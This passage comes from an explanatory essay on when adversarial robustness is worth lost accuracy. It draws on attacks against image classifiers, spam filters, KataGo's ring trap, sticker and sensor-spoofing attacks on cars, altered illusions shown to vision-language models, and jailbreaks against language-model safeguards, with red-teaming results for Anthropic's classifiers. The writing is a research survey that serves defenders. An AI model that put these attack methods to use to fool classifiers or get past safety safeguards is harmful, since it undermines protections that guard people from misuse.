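The calculation also assumes that attackers make only small alterations, since robust accuracy measures accuracy on slightly altered inputs. Gilmer and colleagues argue that real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold up any object. A driver avoiding camera fines can cover the number plate with fake mud or spray it so that the photograph is overexposed. Someone posting an intimate picture to harass a former partner needs the partner to stay recognisable but can change everything else.

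To see how much this freedom matters, they attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence for that dataset. When they changed only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the changes, the network got nothing right. They also drew a line across the digit at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the network and produced an error within six attempts half the time.

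An attacker may not need to alter any inputs, only to submit ordinary ones until the system gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Adversarial training makes it easier whenever it lowers standard accuracy. With the CIFAR-10 figures above, the attacker would need about 200 pictures on average to find an error by the standard model and about 16 to find one by the robust model.

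A designer can include these attackers in the calculation by using the average accuracy gain across all attacks. Suppose only one attack in ten stays within the budget, and the other nine succeed equally often against both CIFAR-10 models. The robust model then gains 7.5 points instead of 75, and the break-even share rises from 7% to 44%. The break-even share would be even higher if the other nine were test set attacks.

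Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how much ordinary errors reveal about security. He argues that security also depends on whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them, and use them against several models. The single-step shift that turned the panda into a gibbon causes errors very predictably in most undefended networks, so an attacker can cause one whenever it is useful. A test set attack yields only the errors that happen to turn up. This is a good reason to fix predictable errors first, but fixing them doesn't help if the attacker has an easier method that the defence doesn't cover.

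### Opponents who respond to the system

So far $q$ has been a fixed number, like the share of rainy days. But opponents attack when they stand to gain, so $q$ depends partly on which system the designer chooses. They also change the form of their attacks. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives the example of fraudsters who learn that very large transactions attract attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones.

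*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter uses naive Bayes, which scores each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if the total score is too high. The spammer can add words typical of legitimate mail. In one version of the game, the spammer loses 1 point for each added word and gains 20 if the message gets through. The spammer therefore looks for the fewest words that will get a message past the filter, and adds none if it would take more than 20.

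Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form and all 481 after the spammer added words. They then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's strategy. For each incoming message, it works out which blocked spam messages a spammer would have turned into this one, and counts their probability towards the probability that the message is spam. This filter missed 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate ones, whereas the ordinary filter had blocked two.

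That is an unusually good result, since it avoids any loss on ordinary mail. But it depends on the filter having an accurate model of the spammer's costs and methods, and on the spammer believing the filter is still the ordinary one. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Words the spammer had used as camouflage became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. Once no spam contained them, the filter again treated them as signs of legitimate mail, and the spammer went back to using them.

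A smaller game, using the CIFAR-10 figures, shows how this affects the attack share. Out of every 1,000 pictures, an opponent can send either 200 altered ones or none. The opponent loses 1 unit for each attempt and gains 3 for each success.

| Designer's choice | Errors per 1,000 without attacks | Errors per 1,000 with attacks | Opponent's profit from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 5 | 204 | 400 |
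| Robust model | 64 | 101 | −52 |

If nobody attacks, the designer prefers the standard model. Attacks on that model are profitable, so the opponent starts attacking and the designer switches to the robust model. Attacks then lose money, so the opponent stops and the designer is tempted to switch back. The only stable outcome is for both sides to choose unpredictably. The opponent attacks just often enough to make the designer's two options equally good, so the long-run attack share equals the break-even share of 7%, and the designer suffers about 77 errors per 1,000.

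A designer who openly installs the robust model and keeps it suffers only 64, because attacking it isn't worthwhile. The logs of that system would show no attacks because the defence deters them, so their absence wouldn't mean that the robust model was unnecessary. A designer therefore shouldn't use the attack share observed under one system in a calculation about another.

This deterrence depends on each attempt requiring effort or money, or carrying some risk. About one attempt in four succeeds against the robust model, so an attacker needs about four tries to find a picture that works and, if it can be reused, can then send thousands of copies. Robustness then deters little unless the operator blocks repeats or penalises failed attempts. Gilmer and colleagues suggest, for example, that a social media site might ban a user the first time they upload a prohibited picture. They also note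 that the defender has a large advantage when an attack method doesn't depend on the particular model, because the defender can collect examples and train on them.

### What camouflage and mimicry show about tolerating errors

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* argues that human vision gave up a negligible amount of accuracy on a tiny range of images to become extremely robust elsewhere. It therefore rejects the defence of fragile classifiers that human vision has illusions too, despite millions of years of evolution. Camouflage and mimicry test this comparison between classifiers and human vision better than Adelson's checkerboard does, because they involve errors that benefit an opponent.

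Reed warblers have to decide whether an egg in their nest belongs to a cuckoo. They can lose the whole brood if they accept a cuckoo's egg, but rejecting eggs is also risky. In 8 of 17 ejections recorded in 1985 and 1986, the birds lost at least one egg of their own. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, followed a population in Cambridgeshire as cuckoos declined and the share of nests with a cuckoo's egg fell from 24% to 1%. The warblers rejected 31 of 42 model eggs that looked unlike their own in the mid-1980s, but only 11 of 59 in 2012.

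This roughly matches the break-even formula, and the birds can also adjust from nest to nest. In the mid-1980s, they rejected only 1 of 25 model eggs that closely resembled their own, but 9 of 23 when the researchers had first put a model of an adult cuckoo at the nest. Thorogood and Davies suggest that variable risk led to the evolution of flexible defences. A designer could copy this by giving robustness more weight when there are signs of an attack, for instance by adjusting $\alpha$ in MixedNUTS.

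Natural selection therefore does favour resistance to deception when deception is common and costly enough. But it can also leave a serious weakness in place because few individuals meet the opponent. Biologists have often expected prey to stay ahead of predators, because the prey is running for its life and the predator only for its dinner. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, show that the rarity of predators can easily outweigh this. In their model, the proportional gain in a prey animal's lifespan from a small reduction in the success rate of attacks is

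$$S=\frac{aN_y}{\mu N_x+apN_y}$$

per unit of reduction. Here $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the numbers of prey and predators, $a$ is how often each predator attacks, $p$ is the share of attacks that succeed, and $\mu$ is the prey's death rate from other causes. Suppose $a$ and $\mu$ are both 1 and $p$ is 0.5. Making attacks one percentage point less successful lengthens the average prey animal's life by 0.67% if there are as many predators as prey, but by only 0.01% if prey outnumber predators a hundred to one. Each death is just as bad for the animal in both cases.

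A system can also tolerate being deceived because the opposite mistake would do more harm. In *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, Pike and Burman (2023) studied harmless animals that resemble dangerous ones by having 30 people play the predator in a computer game. The "dangerous" patterns were about half blue and half yellow, while the harmless ones varied from 20% to 80% blue. Players earned a point for attacking a harmless pattern, but lost a point and got either an electric shock or a vibration for attacking a dangerous one. The players who got shocks wrongly avoided harmless patterns that were less accurate copies than those avoided by the vibration group, by an average of 5.6 percentage points of blue. Similarly, when Dalvi and colleagues raised their ordinary filter's penalty for blocking a legitimate message from 10 to 1,000, the number of unaltered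 spam messages it missed rose from 94 to 165.

Animals also have defences against deception that don't require better judgement from a single look. According to *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, predators may taste prey before eating it when its warning colours become unreliable. In *Finding a signal hidden among noise*, Galloway, Green and colleagues (2020) describe how sharks and rays can find hidden prey, such as flatfish, by their weak electric fields, but caution that nobody knows whether this sense evolved because of camouflage. Drawing design advice from evolution generally has this problem, since a trait that resists deception may exist for another reason, and a missing defence may just not have evolved yet.

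Mimicry also tends to limit itself. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* notes that harmless mimics gain less as they become more common, because they make the warning signal less reliable and predators then benefit from telling mimics apart from the harmful species they imitate. Similarly, some orchids attract male insects by imitating the scent of females, but *Multimodal Plant–Animal Communication* notes that pollinators can learn to avoid them. A deployed classifier has no such protection unless someone retrains it or it learns from its mistakes in use.

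Copies of a classifier are also identical, which makes an exploit more valuable, because an attacker who fools one copy has fooled them all and can share the method within hours. Fork-tailed drongos, by contrast, each lay their own distinctive type of egg. The African cuckoo, which lays its eggs in drongo nests, produces near-perfect imitations on average and covers the same range of types, but it can't know which type it will have to match, so a given egg rarely matches its clutch closely enough. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, combined field experiments with simulations and predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of cuckoo eggs.

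Evolution tolerates illusions, but that justifies designers in tolerating adversarial errors only under fairly narrow conditions. Attacks must be rare or do little harm, and this must remain true after opponents learn about the weakness. Even then, a designer may be responsible for every person an error harms, whereas natural selection acts through differences in reproduction.

### Rare inputs that nobody designed

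Stop signs blown over by the wind need different treatment from signs altered by an attacker, because they don't become more common when a car misreads them. Average loss is therefore a reasonable rule for them, as long as serious errors get more weight. The designer can also collect more examples without worrying that someone will change the next batch to fool the system.

However, the errors may fall mainly on one group of people, which an average doesn't show. Worst-group training addresses this by minimising the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

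$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\mid \text{group } g\big].$$

The designer first assigns every training example to a group. The method then gives more weight to groups with high loss and updates the network using the weighted loss. It adjusts the weights throughout training as the groups' losses change.

The effect on average accuracy depends on why the group was doing badly. In the earlier example with one class nine times as common as the other, the best boundary for average accuracy gets 93.0% of all inputs right but only 46% of the rare class. Treating the classes as groups moves the boundary to zero, where accuracy is 84.1% on both. The rare class gains 38 points and the average falls by about 9. Minimising average loss would give the same boundary if each error on the rare class counted as much as nine on the common one.

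This protection can conflict with robustness. The most robust boundary in that example gets only 12% of unaltered rare inputs right, and moving it to zero lowers overall robust accuracy from 90.1% to 69.1%. So a system hardened against attackers may be much worse for people with unusual inputs.

The loss in average accuracy can be smaller when a network has learned a misleading shortcut. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues tested worst-group training on the task of telling whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Fewer than 1% of the training pictures showed blond men, and a standard network classified blond men correctly less than half the time, despite being about 95% accurate overall. Worst-group training raised accuracy on the worst group to almost 90% and lowered average accuracy by about three points.

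The method didn't work by itself on such large networks because they can fit every training picture, including those of the rare group. Every group's training loss then falls close to zero, and reweighting the groups has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues had to limit this memorising by stopping training early or penalising large network weights.

Worst-group training also protects only the groups that the designer listed. If the designer had put blond men in a single group with all other men, errors on blond men would have been a small part of that group's loss. A group can have the highest loss because its labels are wrong or its pictures are ambiguous. The method may then keep giving that group more weight without improving its accuracy, while accuracy on the other groups falls.

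## The choice in game programs, vehicles and language models

Robustness is worth some loss of accuracy on common inputs once attacks make up a large enough share of all inputs, and that threshold differs from system to system. Researchers have measured some of the factors that determine it for Go programs, cars that read road signs, models that answer questions about pictures, and the safeguards on language models.

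### Go programs

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that professionals use for study, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program also searches through possible continuations. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its common inputs are positions that arise when both sides try to play well.

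Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could look up how KataGo's network would respond in any position, but could not see the network's inner workings.

The attacking program first learned to make KataGo end the game too early, by passing while behind on points. This won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, and the trick failed in all 1,000 test games.

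They trained a new attacker against this version. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. The attacker still won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. It won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million, which can take over an hour per move.

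The attacking program plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned its trap from records of its games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a lead with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

KataGo looks much stronger in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but with a two-stone head start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* puts the value of that head start at about 18 points and quotes Shin as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

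Shin also said that players could once lure Go programs into mistakes but now have to rely on skill, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*. His match is weak evidence that luring them into mistakes no longer works, because he concentrated on holding territory in the deciding game.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the trap by starting 0.08% of its practice games from trap positions. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the resulting versions and two defences of their own. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board.

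| Defence | Wins by an earlier attack | Wins by an attack trained against this version |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | – | 97% |
| Trap positions, to May 2023 | 0 of 50 games | 47% |
| Trap positions, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% |
| More trap positions, to May 2024 | 3% | 75% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 59% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

In the right-hand column, the transformer searched 65,536 positions per move and the other versions searched 4,096. The amount of search varies in the middle column.

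Every defence stopped nearly all the attacks it had already faced, but none stopped a newly trained one. Training the new attacks took only 9% to 26% as much computation as training the networks they beat, except in the case of the transformer, which had received little training. Most of the new attacks used another version of the same trap. A person who can counter one version can counter them all, usually by capturing the small inner group in time, but the networks seem to have learned a separate defence for each version.

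Searching more positions per move only partly protected KataGo. After the nine rounds, the final attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Two other new attackers won 81% and 91% of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096.

The rules of Go don't force a choice between ordinary strength and robustness, since a perfect player would have both. Still, the nine rounds did weaken the network somewhat. With equal search, the hardened network lost 66% of its games against the version it started from, a gap of about 115 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. According to an estimate on KataGo's training website, doubling the program's speed adds 150 to 250 points, so the hardened network might recover the difference with 40% to 70% more computation per move. It could need more, because extra search usually helps less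 when the search is already deep.

A better network design may improve play both in ordinary games and against adversarial attacks. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on the same million human games, one purely convolutional and one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The mixed network won 60.9% of its games against a set of KataGo versions, while the convolutional one won 53.6%. On 24 games from the original attack, the estimated chance of the trap succeeding fell from 70% to 24%. But the defences in the table also did well against existing attacks like this one.

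KataGo itself switched to transformer networks in August 2026. They are stronger in ordinary play, but the 78% in the table is a reason not to assume they also resist the trap.

### Road signs and vehicle sensors

A car's sign reader nearly always sees ordinary signs, but anyone with a printer could add a sticker meant to fool it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether this works on cars that people can buy. They used three published attacks that aim to hide a sign from the camera, and designed the stickers with freely available models. They then drove four popular cars from 2023 and 2024 past stop signs and 25 mph signs. They ran the tests on sunny afternoons in an empty rooftop car park, driving at 5 mph from about 50 metres away.

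Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and model used to design the sticker, only two worked. Both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one research model to another.

One likely reason is that many cars store the signs they detect. Three of the four kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after detecting it for one second, and cleared it only once they had driven past. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the camera could detect the sign. If there are 20 such moments and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 12% of the time.

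When Wang, Xie and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. But memory can't fully explain why attacks failed on real cars, because the only car that the stickers fooled had this memory, while the only car without it resisted them all.

Memory makes the opposite attack easier. A fake sign with a 10% chance of fooling the camera at each of the 20 moments would fool it at least once on 88% of approaches, and the car would then store the false reading. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an attack of this kind on two commercial systems. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs. These tests, also done on a sunny afternoon, had ten runs per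 scenario.

In both studies, success meant the car's display was wrong. A driver watching the road can still read a stop sign the car has missed, so the harm is usually small. It could be much greater in a car that brakes or changes speed by itself.

Extra sensors help less with signs than with obstacles, because neither radar nor LiDAR, which uses laser pulses to measure distance and shape, is designed to read a printed number. For obstacles, a car can check whether the camera and the LiDAR detect an object in the same place. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle sensors and found that most dealt with one sensor at a time. They warn that attackers can also target the rule for combining sensors, by producing matching false signals in both sensors to pass the check.

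*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) reports an 85.5% success rate for a simulated, coordinated attack on camera and LiDAR. The simulation used PointPillars, a program that detects objects in LiDAR data. It left out much of what would make the attack difficult on a road, including sensor noise, changing light and the need to time two signals precisely. The paper describes building the physical equipment as the next step. A second sensor therefore makes an attack harder, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will reject a false obstacle.

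No one knows how often people attack cars in this way. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes involving automated vehicles in reports to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, from July 2021 to May 2024, or about 18 a month. Calculating a risk per mile would also require the distance driven, and the count doesn't show how many crashes began with a perception error. The studies of attacks show what an attacker could do, but they don't count attacks on public roads.

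A designer can estimate how common attacks would have to be for a defence to be worth having. Suppose a defence makes a car misread one extra ordinary sign in every 1,000 but prevents 90 errors for every 100 altered signs. If all errors do equal harm, the defence is worth having only when more than about one sign in 900 is altered. But if attacks on the undefended car succeed only 6.67% of the time, as in the test of four cars, even a perfect defence would be worth having only when more than about one sign in 68 is altered.

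### Classic illusions and pictures that resemble them

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, most of which are ordinary photographs, documents and diagrams. When a picture shows a classic illusion, the illusion is usually unaltered, and the model's training data contains many copies of it with explanations. The model can therefore answer correctly by recognising the figure, without examining it closely.

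In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) showed models pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain none, such as lines that look crooked and are crooked. Many models of the time treated them as illusions.

Watanabe (2026) ran a more detailed test on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*. He made 300 new drawings based on 25 illusions. Each illusion had a normal form, a reversed form, and a control form without the parts that cause the effect. For 13 of the illusions, reversing the drawing should reverse the answer. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrow-like fins make one of two equal lines look longer, and swapping the fins makes the other look longer.

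When Watanabe asked which line was actually longer, or the equivalent for other figures, Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku gave it 3% of the time when it could reason before answering and 13% when it couldn't. The models could also see small differences. When one side of a control drawing really was 10% longer, larger or lighter, Haiku without reasoning picked that side 77% of the time, and in the other three settings the models picked it at least 99% of the time.

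The models gave the illusion answers again when he asked how the pictures looked, and did so 71% to 89% of the time even after he had told them the truth. A person who knows that two lines are equal will still say that one looks longer, so these answers aren't really mistakes. They also depended partly on the drawing. When Sonnet could reason first and chose a side, it chose the illusion's side 85% of the time across the normal and reversed drawings. A model that simply preferred the word "top" would have scored 50%.

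The models' clear errors came on the control drawings. The Ouchi pattern seems to shimmer because its central bars run in a different direction from the bars around them. Watanabe drew a control in which all the bars ran the same way, and the models nearly always said it moved or shimmered. The notched discs in the Kanizsa figure seem to mark the corners of a triangle. When he turned the notches outwards, the models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time. In summaries of their reasoning from an earlier check, the models had named the illusion and its "typical" answer before giving that answer.

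Sonnet used more of the detail in another figure, the rotating snakes, whose rings seem to turn. It wrongly labelled the control as rotating too. But when it could reason before answering, it nearly always gave the direction people see in the normal and reversed drawings. Haiku gave the same direction for every drawing.

Watanabe's results can't show whether the models experience anything like an illusion or have learned how people describe these figures. He tested two models from one developer and didn't test people on the drawings. Neither limitation affects the finding that a model can answer from a figure's general shape when the detail that matters has changed.

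A designer shouldn't have to give up accuracy on genuine illusions to correct this error, because the genuine and control drawings are visibly different and a model that examined them closely could get both right. The error is mostly harmless in a puzzle, but it could matter when a model inspects a damaged part that looks almost like a normal one.

Someone who wants to mislead a model can use much stronger methods than altering an illusion. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested one such method, small pixel changes, and found that at a budget of 8/255 it fooled GPT-5 far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models with similar uses can therefore differ greatly in robustness.

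### Safeguards on language models

Most people use language models for harmless purposes, but a few look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to provide help its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works for many different requests. A safeguard can fail by refusing a harmless request, which usually wastes some of the user's time, or by allowing a dangerous answer, which could help someone cause serious harm.

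The AI company Anthropic uses separate classifiers to detect and block such exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these classifiers resisted varied jailbreak attempts kept out of their training, including unfamiliar attack strategies. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

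Anthropic later reduced this overhead. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system. A linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, monitors every exchange using very little computation. A classifier that uses more computation runs only when an exchange needs a second check. If the first check takes 1 unit of computation, the second takes 100, and 2% of exchanges need both, the average is 3 units per exchange, compared with 100 if the second check ran on every exchange.

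The system refused 0.05% of real queries. Some of those queries may have been dangerous, so the share of harmless queries it refused could be lower. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.38 points, which was an increase measured over conversations. The paper's 3.5% compute overhead is relative to the previous generation of the system, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23.7% either.

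The developers measured resistance by counting the serious flaws found by red-teamers, who try to break a system on its developer's behalf. The red-teamers found 0.00505 flaws per 1,000 queries, or about one in 198,000, the lowest rate of the systems compared. If that rate reflects a single flaw, the true rate could be more than five times as high.

Red-teaming is a harder test than a fixed list of old attacks because red-teamers can change their approach when an attempt fails. In Go, the two kinds of test gave enormously different results. But one flaw per 198,000 queries is not the rate of dangerous answers, because someone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it for many requests and share it until the developer notices and blocks it.

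The refusal rate seems low enough to justify the safeguard even if dangerous requests are extremely rare. Suppose the classifiers wrongly refuse one harmless query in 2,000 and stop almost every dangerous answer the model would otherwise give. If a dangerous answer does 10,000 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal, the safeguard is worth having when more than one query in 20 million would otherwise produce such an answer. The factor of 10,000 is invented, but even with a factor of 100, the safeguard is worth having when the rate is above one in 200,000.

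Mistaken refusals still matter on a large service. At a million queries a day, a rate of one in 2,000 means 500 mistaken refusals daily. These may fall mostly on people who ask about subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as biology teachers or security researchers, and the average refusal rate would not show this.

### Which systems should favour common inputs

KataGo should favour common positions when people use it to study Go. Professionals want good advice about positions that arise in real games, and a stranger who beats the program with a trap does them no harm. Its developers sensibly add a small number of trap positions to training and devote the rest to ordinary play. A website that offered prizes for beating KataGo should give traps much more weight, because players would learn them and keep using them.

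A sign display in a car with an attentive driver should also favour accuracy on ordinary signs. Altered signs worked poorly as attacks in the broadest test on real cars, and the driver can read the signs too. Automatic braking and driverless cars need more protection, because an error can kill and one altered sign can affect every passing car of the same model. Designers should still start with measures that also help in ordinary traffic, such as a second sensor. They should have better evidence about attacks before they accept a defence that makes cars misread more ordinary signs.

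Developers of vision-language models should treat errors on altered illusions as a sign that the model uses too little of the detail in a picture, not as a good reason to sacrifice accuracy on ordinary pictures. Deliberate attacks on pictures deserve more weight when a model's answer leads directly to an action, such as approving a payment, because an attacker can then profit from each success.

Safeguards against serious misuse should give the most weight to adversarially constructed inputs. Attackers search for weaknesses and share what they find, and one success can do far more harm than thousands of mistaken refusals. Robustness also reduces accuracy on common inputs less here than in image classifiers. Adversarial training can change a classifier's answers to every picture, whereas a separate safeguard affects a language model's answers only when it blocks them.
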